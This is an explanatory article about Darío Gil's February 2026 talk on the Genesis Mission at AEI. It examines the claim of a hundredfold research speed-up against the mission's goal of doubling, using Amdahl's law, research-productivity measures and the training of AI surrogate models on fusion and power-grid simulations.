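# Darío Gil's February 2026 Talk on the Genesis Mission at the American Enterprise Institute

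## The talk, the speaker and the programme he leads

The Genesis Mission is a United States government programme to speed up science and engineering with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and made the Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for it. Darío Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science, directs the programme. On 25 February 2026 he spoke about it at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington.

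According to the press account of the event, Gil predicted that research will be able to go a hundred times faster. He expected the speed-up to come from connecting technology companies, universities and federal laboratories in what he called an "internet of science". The programme was then 93 days old and had a director, a list of problems to work on and a first round of grants, but DOE was still preparing the first public demonstration of the system on which the prediction depends.

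### Gil and the national laboratories

Gil came to the United States from Spain as an exchange student in his last year of high school and later earned a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He then worked at IBM for 22 years and became director of IBM Research, one of the world's largest corporate laboratories. In *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community*, Gil (2025) told DOE staff that one high point came in May 2016, when his team put a quantum computer online for outsiders to use. A quantum computer calculates with the states of quantum systems and could be far faster than an ordinary computer for certain problems.

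He also had experience in science policy. In Trump's first term he sat on the president's council of science and technology advisers, and he later chaired the National Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation. While at IBM he was a driving force behind the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. The consortium, a modest precedent for what he now wants to build, let companies, universities and federal laboratories share supercomputers for pandemic research.

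Gil outlined much of the later programme at his nomination hearing on 10 April 2025. McKenzie's *DOE Science Nominee Bullish on AI, Quantum, and Fusion* (2025) reports that he told senators it was time to build a "quantum-centric supercomputer" and to make AI better at advancing scientific discovery. He also proposed a new version of the National Defense Education Act, the 1958 law that funded science teaching after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The Senate confirmed him by 51 votes to 47 on 18 September 2025, in a single vote on a group of nominees, according to his profile on the American Institute of Physics event page *Baker Institute* (2025). He signed a letter to staff as director of the Genesis Mission dated 24 November 2025, the day of the executive order (Department of Energy, 2025).

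His office is the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences. It pays for work on fusion, particle physics, materials, biology and advanced computing, and it supports all 17 of DOE's national laboratories. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a technology and national security think tank, says he oversees more than 40,000 scientists. The laboratory system goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Some laboratories still design nuclear weapons, while others run particle accelerators, X-ray sources and supercomputers that outside scientists can apply to use.

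The AI programme went to DOE because the department already had some of the world's largest research computers, along with the instruments and decades of measurements that an AI system for science would need.

### The executive order

Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), starts from the premise that the United States is in a race for dominance in AI and needs an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition". It directs DOE to use federal agencies' very large stock of scientific data to train foundation models, which are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks, and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The order calls the combined computers, data, models and laboratory tools the American Science and Security Platform.

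The Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, is responsible for all this. The order lets him hand daily operations to a senior political appointee, and Gil has that role. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. AIP reported that DOE named three focus areas at the launch: American energy dominance, discovery science and national security.

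Trump also set a timetable, with deadlines counted from the date of the order.

| Time allowed | Date | Task for the Secretary of Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | Submit a list of at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available to the mission, including those of industry partners |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies |
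| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review which laboratories have robotic equipment that AI could direct |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working capability of the platform on at least one challenge |
| 1 year | 24 November 2026 | Report to the president on progress, then do so every year |

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct how DOE uses the money and powers it already has, but only Congress can appropriate more money. This order accordingly applies "subject to the availability of appropriations". It also gives nobody the right to sue if DOE misses a deadline. The most important deadline in the table required the Secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" a first capability by August 2026, so a serious attempt that failed would arguably have met the requirement.

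In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) described the first year's tasks as mainly coordination and planning. They noted that DOE could start with existing money because Congress had earlier set aside $150 million, available through September 2026, for closely related work on AI models. They thought the role of other agencies was the weakest part, calling it "more aspirational". Participating agencies must use the platform, but only as far as their budgets and legal powers allow. Sokhansanj and Arnold also pointed out that Trump had left open who could use the platform and whether it would serve science broadly or mostly national security.

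Gil does not seem to dispute the limits. In a June 2026 interview for Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he said that for the mission to outlast political change, Congress would have to increase research funding and pass a bipartisan law codifying the Genesis Mission.

After Gil's talk, on 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The legal definition stayed the same. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, so the new usage can mislead. In DOE documents from after that date, "super intelligence" means the technology that Gil called AI in February.

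### February 2026

Gil spoke at AEI on Wednesday 25 February, near the end of a busy month. DOE launched a consortium for the mission's outside partners on 9 February, and on 12 February it published 26 challenges, six more than the order's minimum. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), they range from securing the country's supply of critical minerals to delivering faster, safer and cheaper nuclear energy. On 18 February the department brought university leaders and science philanthropies to Crystal City, Virginia, just outside Washington. The department's agenda, *DOE Genesis Mission University/Science Philanthropy Summit* (2026), lists 35 minutes for Gil to answer questions, followed by a panel with the presidents of Purdue, Carnegie Mellon and Stony Brook universities. The deadline for DOE's survey of available computers was 22 February.

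In December, DOE had announced $320 million for AI projects, most of it for the national laboratories, as Zhang reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025). It did not yet have a demonstration, but Gil told FedScoop, a government technology news site, around this time that the department would show "quite a lot of results this year". DOE planned to present a minimum viable product, the simplest usable version of a system, later in 2026.

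When he gave the talk, Gil was still recruiting partners and had challenges to assign. Most of what he could tell the audience was about what the programme would become.

### The reported remarks

AEI billed the event as "A conversation with Darío Gil: AI for Scientific Discovery", from 10 to 11 am on Wednesday 25 February, according to AIP's *The Week of Feb 23, 2026* (2026). The account of what Gil said relies on a single trade-press report, Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). That report gives the day as Tuesday in its text and Wednesday in its photo caption, and the AIP listing confirms Wednesday. The hundredfold figure in the report is the reporter's paraphrase, not a quotation.

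The article, published on 27 February, opens with that figure. According to Gil, a future is coming in which research can go a hundred times faster. The article gives no date for this and does not specify which kinds of research he meant or how he would measure their speed. In his November letter, Gil set a lower target, for American scientists and engineers to become twice as productive and have twice the impact in ten years, and did not include the hundredfold figure.

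Most of Gil's other remarks can be checked against similar points he had put in writing or made again later. "For the first time ever we can imagine an internet of science," he said at AEI, and he described the mission as building the world's "most complex and capable scientific instrument". He had already used versions of the second phrase in his letter and in the testimony to Congress that the Department of Energy (2025) released in December. The "instrument" is a network of supercomputers, AI systems, quantum computers, laboratory equipment and data. Gil explained why he calls it an instrument to Nuwer (2026) in *Darío Gil*, an interview for *Scientific American*. Telescopes and microscopes changed how people see very large, distant and small things, he argued, and AI and quantum supercomputers will change how they make sense of very complex ones.

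The phrase "internet of science" is not in the November letter, so it may have been coined later. Gil was still using it nine months after the talk, when he spoke to Zhang (2026) for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

He then turned to simulation, which the laboratories already do well. A simulation is a computer calculation of how a physical system behaves, based on the equations that govern it. To find out how heat spreads through a block of metal, for instance, a program can divide the block into thousands of small cells and calculate the temperature of each one, moment by moment, from the temperatures of its neighbours. Researchers use simulations to try out ideas that would be slow, expensive or dangerous to test with real equipment, but a detailed simulation can occupy a supercomputer for days.

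Gil hoped, again in paraphrase, to train AI on the data these simulations produce. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. A model trained on the results of many simulations may be able to predict the result of a new one without doing the full calculation. Broadband Breakfast wrote that "large language models", the kind behind chatbots, would do this. Gil may have said so, or the reporter may have chosen the most familiar term. Trump's order uses a broader term, "domain-specific foundation models", and includes data generated on DOE's own computers among the material the platform should offer.

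According to the reporter, Gil next said that AI could take over all of the scientific method, from background research and forming a hypothesis to designing the experiment, running simulations and analysing the results. This is a job for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as code, databases or laboratory equipment. A chatbot asked for a better battery material would list suggestions, whereas an agent could search the literature, write a simulation, run it, and use the result to choose the next candidate.

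Gil said that AI makes possible "agentic workflows that take a complex scientific chain", meaning sequences of research steps that agents carry out in whole or in part. He added that five years ago this "was science fiction". His remark as reported goes somewhat further than the order, in which agents test hypotheses and automate workflows, because he described agents that also generate the hypotheses.

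The article reported that none of it would work without the large AI supercomputers of Silicon Valley, and named Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia as DOE's partners. This is also a paraphrase of Gil, but a safe one given his other statements. In November he had written that several private AI supercomputers were under construction at tens of billions of dollars each, whereas the government used to be impressed by machines that cost billions. He told his staff that partnerships were "our only path to success". At AEI he spoke of mobilising the "entire capacity of capital, innovation, and scientific and engineering expertise" in the country's research system.

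Gil described the universities' role as mainly teaching students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics how to use AI in their research. DOE was still working out what this would involve. AIP's listing for the week of the talk includes a request from the department for advice on training a workforce for the mission, open until 4 March.

Gil also acknowledged that many people in AI worry about the risks of scaling up these systems so quickly. He thought the critics would see AI's value once it had helped to advance fusion energy or quantum computing, and he put particular faith in young scientists who are "native to this way of thinking". Broadband Breakfast did not report him discussing any specific danger. He said he wanted an approach in which "everybody's invited, everybody can participate". That is hard to reconcile with the order, which requires DOE to vet and authorise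 everyone who wants to use the platform and to apply "uniform and stringent" controls to outsiders' access to data.

The last subject was China. Gil believes the United States has to move quickly to compete with it in AI, Broadband Breakfast reported. He had been blunter in November, when he called China "our most formidable competitor and adversary". At AEI he seemed more troubled by an obstacle at home. The technology "is moving faster than people think", he said, and people in his position face a "diffusion barrier" in getting the message to those whose help they need. He did not name them in the passages that Broadband Breakfast printed. "The Genesis mission has to scale," he said. The order behind it provides no money, so scaling depends a good deal on Congress.

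## What "a hundredfold faster" means beside the official goal of doubling

At AEI, Gil reportedly predicted a hundredfold speed-up, which is fifty times the official goal of the programme he leads. In its launch announcement, DOE promised to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". Both figures could still be right, because a hundredfold gain in one part of research can produce a much smaller gain overall, depending on which part speeds up.

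### Four possible meanings

A single task might speed up, so that a calculation that took 100 hours takes one. Some tasks are already close to this. Power Magazine's *The Genesis Mission* summarises a 2026 podcast interview in which Gil said that Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York is building an AI model that can make calculations of power flow in an electricity grid 100 times faster. He also said that in fusion research, AI models trained on simulations make predictions thousands to tens of thousands of times faster than the simulations can.

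A whole project might finish a hundred times faster. A five-year project would then take about 18 days from the first question to the published answer.

Each scientist might produce a hundred times as much without any project being quick, for example by using AI agents to run a hundred five-year projects side by side.

The most demanding meaning is a hundred times as many discoveries per dollar, because the cost of the AI and its computers then counts against the gain. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen roughly eightyfold since 1950, according to *Science*, a report to the president on the state of American research (Kratsios 2026). A hundredfold improvement would more than reverse that decline.

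Broadband Breakfast reported Gil's prediction as one about acceleration, so it fits a task or a project better than output or cost. His other remarks at AEI do not settle whether he meant a task or a project. He talked about quick predictions from simulation data, which would speed up a task, and about agents carrying out the entire scientific method, which would speed up a project.

### The goal of doubling

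Doubling research productivity in ten years takes growth of about 7.2% a year, while a hundredfold rise takes about 58.5%. At the slower rate, research would need 66 years to become a hundred times as productive. In his November 2025 letter, Gil asked the national laboratories to double their productivity in five years, which takes growth of 14.9% a year.

It is less clear what should double, because the official sources give different quantities. The launch announcement refers to science and engineering. In *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil*, Gil (2025) told a House committee in December that the aim was to double the productivity and impact of research and development (R&D) in the United States. The Department of Energy's mission website, *Genesis Mission*, refers to "American research and innovation". Gil told the committee that R&D is a trillion-dollar activity and that the private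 sector carries out nearly 70% of it. Few people would call much of that private work science.

The Department of Energy's *Genesis University Summit Breakout Summaries Report* (2026) also pairs the goal of doubling with cutting the time for critical discoveries "from years to months". Going from three years to three months, for example, would be a twelvefold speed-up, well above twofold and well below a hundredfold.

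### How a hundredfold speed-up can become a doubling

Computer designers have a formula for this situation. Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframe computers for IBM, argued in 1967 that the part of a program that cannot go faster limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Amdahl's law, as engineers now call it, applies to any job made of consecutive steps:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the work that was later accelerated, and s is how many times faster that work became. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p and the accelerated part now takes p/s. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, and the overall speedup is 1 divided by that total.

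With s = 100, accelerating half of the work makes the whole job 1.98 times faster. Accelerating 90% makes it 9.2 times faster, and accelerating 99% makes it 50 times faster. Even if the accelerated part took no time, the overall speedup could not exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 2 when p is one half. For a project to finish a hundred times sooner, the work that AI does not accelerate must take less than 1% of the original time.

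Suppose a team's search for a better battery material takes 100 weeks. The durations in this table are invented, and each column shows how many weeks each stage would take.

| Stage | Without AI | AI speeds up simulation 100 times | AI speeds up all desk work 100 times | Robots also speed up lab work 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a grant decision | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Reading and choosing candidates | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
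| Simulating the candidates | 30 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Making and testing samples | 18 | 18 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Analysing the data | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Peer review | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total weeks** | **100** | **70.3** | **50.5** | **37** |
| **Overall speedup** | **1** | **1.4** | **2.0** | **2.7** |

Speeding up only the simulations a hundredfold saves about 30 weeks. A ten-thousandfold speed-up would save only two more days. When AI also takes over the reading and the analysis, the project goes twice as fast, which happens to match the official goal. Installing robots would then save more time, but cutting the funder's decision time from 26 weeks to 13 would save almost as much.

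Delays outside the laboratory are large. Kratsios, who shares responsibility for the mission with DOE, writes that a young scientist spends two to four months drafting a proposal and, if she sends it to the National Institutes of Health in February, will be lucky to have an answer by the end of the year. He also cites a finding that investigators spend nearly half of their federally funded research time on paperwork. If AI did everything except the paperwork instantly, their output would only about double. AI can fill in forms too, but someone still has to read them. Kratsios himself warns that old institutions will slow down even the most capable models and that people will still have to build instruments and prototypes.

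Requarth's critical essay *AI won't fix a broken system* compares speeding up research with AI to adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the queue, a comparison it takes from another analysis. This is an illustration of Amdahl's law, and it is a good objection to expecting a hundredfold gain from AI alone. It is a weaker objection to expecting a doubling, which is possible even if a good deal of the research process stays as slow as it is now.

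DOE's targets for its 26 challenges show a similar gap between tasks and projects. According to the think tank IFP's summary in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, DOE wants electricity grid decisions to be made 20 to 100 times faster, but it wants the cost and reliability of electricity to improve by at least 10%. For nuclear power, where companies have to license, manufacture and build a reactor after designing it, the target is a schedule at least twice as fast.

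### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes that steps happen one after another. Real teams overlap their work, which can make the gain smaller or larger. If the battery team ran its 30 weeks of simulations during the 26-week wait for the grant, making them a hundred times faster would save only about four weeks. But a team can also work on something else while it waits. If the grant decision and peer review require no work from the team, the AI in the third column cuts its working time from 68 weeks to 18.5. Output per scientist is then 3.7 times as high, although each project finishes only twice as fast.

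The arithmetic changes when the fast and slow work belong to separate projects. Suppose 1% of American research becomes a hundred times as productive and the other 99% stays the same. If the country used to produce 100 results a year, it now produces 199. The slow work doesn't hold back the fast work, so a hundredfold gain in a tiny part of science would nearly double the total. This is a second way for both of Gil's figures to be true, but only if results in different fields are worth the same and the hundredth result in the fast field is worth as much as the first.

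Some projects become possible only at the new speed. Gil's grid example is a study of the Texas network that covers more than 1,000 places to connect new equipment, 4,000 possible failures and ten 24-hour patterns of demand in five-minute steps, for a total of roughly 10 billion calculations. These would take 20 years by the usual method, and the Brookhaven team expects to finish in two months. Planners would be unlikely to start a 20-year study, so the added speed lets them do a study they would otherwise go without, a benefit that the ratio of old time to new time does not capture well.

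AI can also remove a stage, for instance when a prediction is good enough to make the experiment unnecessary. In the formula, that stage's time falls to zero. But the formula doesn't account for stages that AI adds, and checking may be one of them. A week before Gil's AEI talk, Duraisamy (2026) reported in *Some insights from the Genesis Mission University Summit 02/18* that people usually took doubling productivity to mean speed. He thought trust was the harder problem. He wrote that establishing where a model is reliable takes years of sustained work, and that AI might make that work much more complex.

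### The argument for a hundredfold

Broadband Breakfast did not report Gil setting out a formal argument. His remarks fit together if they are reconstructed as follows:

1. AI models can predict the results of simulations and experiments much faster than existing methods can produce them.
2. AI agents can link these predictions to the other steps of research.
3. Researchers can share the computers, data and instruments that the agents need.
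4. Companies, universities and laboratories will take part.
5. Therefore research can go a hundred times faster.

The claim about prediction supports a hundredfold speed-up of individual tasks, and some tasks are already that much faster. It does not show how much of a project consists of such tasks.

Agents could extend the gain to whole projects, since every step they take over raises p. For a hundredfold gain, though, the steps they cannot speed up must take almost no time. The steps that Gil reportedly listed at AEI can all happen on a computer, and they do not include making a sample, running the physical experiment or getting the money. Gil had given part of an answer in his December testimony, where he described loops "that go from computing to the real world and back" through robotic chemistry laboratories and other equipment. Robots would have to be very fast to get the physical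 work under 1% of the project's original time.

Sharing would mostly raise output per scientist, because people would spend less time waiting for a computer or rebuilding a dataset that someone else already has. But it would not add computing capacity, which is also short. Zhang (2026) reports in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* that Gil, visiting Brookhaven in early February, called the gap between the computing researchers could make use of and what was available "massive".

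Wide participation would allow more research to benefit, but it would do less for discoveries per dollar, because companies' contributions also count as inputs. If they double the resources and discoveries also double, productivity stays the same.

Gil qualified the argument at Brookhaven, saying that some scientific problems might not suit AI yet because they lack the right data or need methods that do not exist. The best candidates, he said, have "good data scaling laws", meaning that a model keeps improving as it gets larger and trains on more data. *AI in Science*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, also finds that the value of AI varies by field and by stage of research. It is high for design tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and less obvious for tools that help researchers come up with questions. The paper also treats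 human judgment as indispensable where data are sparse.

So the premises make a good case for hundredfold gains in particular tasks and a reasonable one for doubling the pace of many projects, but they do not establish a hundredfold gain for research in general.

### Measuring research productivity

Research productivity is output divided by input. The input is fairly easy to count in dollars or people, but there is no agreed unit of discovery.

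The best-known attempt is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. The paper divides the growth rate of something that research improves, such as the number of transistors on a chip, by the number of researchers working on it. Kratsios uses this approach to argue that American science has slowed. He writes that the number of researchers needed to double the density of transistors has risen more than eighteenfold since the early 1970s, which implies that productivity fell by 7% a year. In agriculture, research effort has grown by a factor of 3 to 25 since 1969, depending on the measure, while crop yields have kept growing at a mostly steady rate. In medicine, the years of life saved per clinical trial peaked in the mid-1980s and then dropped sharply.

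Much of the dispute is about the numerator, the growth rate. Because it is a percentage, going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. Someone who counts transistors added instead of doublings will conclude that chip researchers have become enormously more productive. The economist Thomas Philippon made a related objection for the whole economy in *Additive Growth* (2022), arguing that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. On that view, a falling growth rate is normal and need not mean that research is getting worse.

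People who accept the decline disagree about its cause. The think tank CSIS, in *The Genesis Mission*, lists several explanations: the easy discoveries are gone, researchers are less able than they were, or the boundaries between disciplines push them into narrow problems. Kratsios rejects the idea that the easy discoveries have run out. He points out that a professor told Max Planck that physics was nearly finished, and that Planck's work on quantum mechanics later transformed the field. The example shows that experts can be badly wrong about what remains to be found, but not that the next discovery will be easy.

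The cause matters for Gil's prediction. If the remaining discoveries are inherently harder to make, faster prediction might be what scientists need. If the trouble is paperwork or narrow disciplines, a better computer will help much less.

The decline also makes "doubling" ambiguous. Suppose research productivity were falling everywhere by 7% a year, as Kratsios reports for chips. After ten years it would be at 48% of today's level. An AI programme that doubled it relative to that trend would bring it back to 97% of today's level. To double it relative to today, AI would have to make research about four times as productive as it would otherwise have been. DOE could reasonably call either result a doubling unless it specifies the baseline in advance.

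### AI's effect on scientists and on science

In early 2026 *Nature* published *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, a study by Hao, Xu and colleagues that people often summarise as showing that AI is good for scientists and bad for science. The study covered 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, according to Physics World. It used a language model to identify papers that had used AI. The model scored 0.875 against experts' labels, on a scale where 1 means that it found every AI paper and flagged no others.

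The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.85 times as many citations as those who did not. They also became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.63%, and their engagement with one another's work fell by 22%. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Hao and colleagues attributed the pattern to AI drawing researchers towards the areas with the most data, where it tends to automate established fields instead of opening new ones.

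Measured by papers, AI users produced about three times as much, which is far closer to the official goal of doubling than to a hundredfold increase. Even this may overstate the effect of AI, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may have been the first to adopt it. But most of the papers date from before AI agents could do much research, so the result is not an upper limit on what agents might achieve.

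The popular summary overstates what the study shows about science as a whole. The study measured how widely scientists spread their attention, and a narrower range of topics could still yield more discoveries. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), which reviews this and other work, calls the evidence mixed and finds ways AI can both help and constrain creativity.

The narrowing should still worry Gil. His test for a good problem is whether more data and larger models keep improving the result, which favours the data-rich areas where the study found scientists gathering. A programme that chooses problems this way could produce many more results while questions without data fall further behind. It could then meet a productivity goal but do little for the "impact" that DOE also wants to double.

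### What would count as success

In the podcast interview, Gil explained how to tell whether the mission had worked, since it has no single endpoint like the Moon landing. He used AlphaFold as his benchmark. Researchers had determined about 200,000 protein structures in 50 years, and AlphaFold, trained on those, predicted 200 million in two years. Gil said success would mean 50 to 100 comparable breakthroughs across all of science within three to five years. He also wanted to leave a lasting platform, AI that is excellent at physics and chemistry, and graduates who know both their subject and the AI tools.

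This is more concrete than doubling, and much more ambitious than it sounds. It implies at least ten breakthroughs a year on the scale of AlphaFold, which earned its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Someone would also have to judge which breakthroughs are comparable. AlphaFold increased the number of available protein structures a thousandfold, but a predicted structure is not equivalent to a measured one, and nobody would claim that biology as a whole became a thousand times more productive. A count of breakthroughs also leaves out their cost, so it measures impact better than productivity.

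Gil returned to the official goal later in the year at an Amazon Web Services event. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* reports him saying that the mission aimed to double the productivity and impact of the country's "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine". ExchangeMonitor's *DOE expects Genesis Mission to double R&D productivity over next decade* (2026) dates the remark to 29 June. Gil put most weight on grading the mission by whether it built advanced AI models for science. He also wanted it to solve problems "faster and more impactfully than before". Neither outcome measures national productivity. Applying the goal to the whole trillion dollars makes the mission's effect even harder to measure. Companies do most of that research and are adopting AI whether or not DOE helps them, so even a well-measured doubling would not show how much of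 it the Genesis Mission had caused.

At the time of the December 2025 hearing, two months before the AEI talk, DOE was still identifying quantitative and qualitative measures of success, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. The measures were to cover the capabilities of the platform and its models and how well DOE carried out its projects. They could show whether the programme is on schedule, but not whether American research had become twice as productive.

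Gil gave no baseline or unit of measurement for the doubling in his letter, his testimony or his reported remarks in June. In mid-2026 IFP was still urging DOE to define quantifiable outcomes, such as how far it intends to cut the price of electricity or the cost of nuclear cleanup, and wanted Congress to ask for progress reports against them. When Zhang interviewed Gil for the mission's first anniversary in November, she still described its aim as doubling scientific productivity within a decade.

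## AI models trained on simulations

Gil suggested that the national laboratories' simulations could become training data for AI, which would then predict results directly. Researchers were doing this well before the Genesis Mission, and it gives the largest speed-ups of anything he discussed, often far more than a hundredfold. But those figures are for a single prediction. The time saved over a whole study depends on how many predictions it needs, and the accuracy depends on how good the original simulation was.

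### Language models and surrogate models

Broadband Breakfast wrote that large language models would make the predictions. A language model trains on text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It might give a plausible number for the temperature at the edge of a fusion plasma, but that number would come from patterns in what people have written about plasmas.

Most researchers use surrogate models for this work. A surrogate takes the same inputs as a simulation and estimates its output. Surrogates are usually built for a narrow task. *Shadow masks predictions in SPARC tokamak plasma-facing components*, a 2025 paper on a fusion machine under construction in Massachusetts, describes a surrogate that takes the plasma current and a few numbers about the magnetic field. It predicts which surfaces in the machine's exhaust lie in shadow, sheltered from heat by the shape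 of the components around them, and how much heat reaches each part.

Surrogates can also be small. One recent fusion surrogate from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has 4.3 million adjustable numbers, compared with billions in large language models. It takes up 16.5 megabytes, about as much as a few phone photos. Gil, by contrast, spoke in his December testimony of encoding the structure of nature in "massive neural networks".

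A language model can use a surrogate as a tool. The language model writes a request with the surrogate's name and input values, and an ordinary program runs the surrogate and returns the result as text. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes such a system for laser fusion, in which agents built on language models run simulations, train a surrogate on the results and use it to improve the design of a fuel capsule. Someone could loosely say that the language model predicted the result, which may be all that Gil or the reporter meant.

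The two kinds of model can share a design. *Predictive Hydrodynamic Simulations for Laser Direct-drive Implosion Experiments via Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to process the changing strength of a laser pulse. But the model is trained on physical quantities, so it is not a large language model.

### How to build a surrogate

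The Oak Ridge model is a good example of the method. *Cycle-Consistent and Uncertainty-Aware Neural Surrogates for Tokamak Edge Plasmas* (Diaw, De Pascuale and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which is designed to predict conditions at the edge of the plasma in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Heat and particles leave the plasma through this edge and can damage the machine's wall. The standard simulation program, SOLPS-ITER, often takes many hours to calculate one case.

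The team first chose five inputs and a range for each. The inputs were the power flowing into the edge, two rates of fuel supply, and two measures of how easily particles and heat leak across the magnetic field. The power ranged from 2 to 16 megawatts.

Diaw and colleagues then had to run the simulation many times. Trying every combination of ten values for each input would have taken 100,000 runs, so they used Latin hypercube sampling instead. This method divides each input's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses every slice once, so a modest number of runs covers the whole range. They obtained 760 usable runs. SOLPS-ITER often fails to reach an answer, and in an earlier set of 4,096 runs by other researchers, about 29% broke down. The Oak Ridge team started each run from the finished result of a similar one, and more than 95% reached an answer.

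Then came training. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest version, a training program looks for the weights that minimise the mean squared error:

error(θ) = (1/N) × Σ (f_θ(x_i) − y_i)²

Here x_i stands for the inputs of simulation run i, y_i for its result, f_θ(x_i) for the network's prediction with weights θ, and N for the number of runs. The program calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, adjusts all the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Diaw and colleagues used a more elaborate error measure that emphasizes places where conditions change sharply.

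The team trained on 608 runs and held back the other 152 as a test, because a network with millions of weights can reproduce its training examples closely and still predict new cases badly. On the test runs, the typical error was 0.6% to 2.5% of each quantity's range. But an error that is small relative to the range can still be large relative to the lowest values. The average error in electron temperature was about 12 electronvolts (eV, a unit physicists use for plasma temperature), which is small compared with the temperature of the hottest plasma in the simulations but more than that of the coldest.

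To estimate uncertainty, Diaw and colleagues trained a separate set of five networks, each on a different random part of the data, and compared their predictions. Strong disagreement suggests that the data are not sufficient to determine the answer. The networks disagreed strongly on about 13% of the points at the inner end of the plasma's exhaust and about 3% at the outer end. The inner end is harder to predict because it switches abruptly between hot and cold states.

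Finally, researchers run the full simulation for the doubtful cases and add the results to the training data. This method, called active learning, concentrates the computationally intensive runs where the surrogate is weakest. The Oak Ridge team named the inner exhaust the top priority for new runs.

### Why a prediction is cheap, and when it pays

SOLPS-ITER reaches an answer by repeatedly updating its thousands of cells until conditions settle. Dasbach, Brezinsek and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep-Learning based surrogate models for plasma exhaust simulations* that their runs took between 100,000 and a million steps.

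The surrogate predicts the final state directly from the inputs, without computing the steps in between. Dasbach and colleagues used networks with ten layers of 1,000 units each, so predicting the temperature in all 5,200 cells takes about 14 million multiplications, done once, which is very little work for a modern processor. The Oak Ridge model takes 16 milliseconds on a single processor core. According to Diaw and colleagues, that is 100,000 to a million times faster than the simulation.

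Someone has to pay for the training runs first. Suppose a simulation takes one hour, a surrogate is 10,000 times faster, and training it requires 1,000 simulation runs. If training itself costs nothing, then

speedup of the study = N / (T + N/s)

where N is the number of predictions the study needs, T is the number of training runs and s is how many times faster the surrogate is.

| Predictions needed | Hours with simulation alone | Hours with surrogate, including training runs | Speedup |
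|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1,000.05 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000.2 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,010 | 99 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

The same surrogate makes one study 99 times faster, another only twice as fast, and a small one slower. Gil's hundredfold speedup is about right for a study with 100,000 predictions. Rerunning the full simulation to check 1% of those cases adds 1,000 hours and reduces the speedup from 99 to about 50. With 1% of cases checked, no surrogate could make the study more than 100 times faster, because the checks alone take 1% of the original time. Amdahl's law describes the same kind of limit.

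Some studies need enough predictions to justify running the simulations used to train a surrogate. Dasbach and colleagues started 10,240 simulations to train and test theirs, then used it to predict the results of 40,000 combinations of two gas flows in a single study of JET, a large British tokamak. The case is even stronger for power grids, because operators must continually check what would happen if any one line or generator failed. According to *Enhancing Power Flow Estimation with Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Networks* (2025), MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, checks over 10,000 possible failures every five minutes, or more than 120,000 calculations an hour.

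Some uses depend on how quickly each result arrives, rather than on total computer time. A tokamak's control system has to respond within 1 to 10 milliseconds, so it can't use a simulation that takes hours, even with unlimited computers. Speed also matters in design. *Generative modeling for fusion* (2026) studies fast particles escaping from a stellarator, a twisted relative of the tokamak, and notes that the simulation usually takes too much computation to use in designing one. Researchers can only use it to evaluate a design they already have. A fast surrogate could let them search through thousands of designs.

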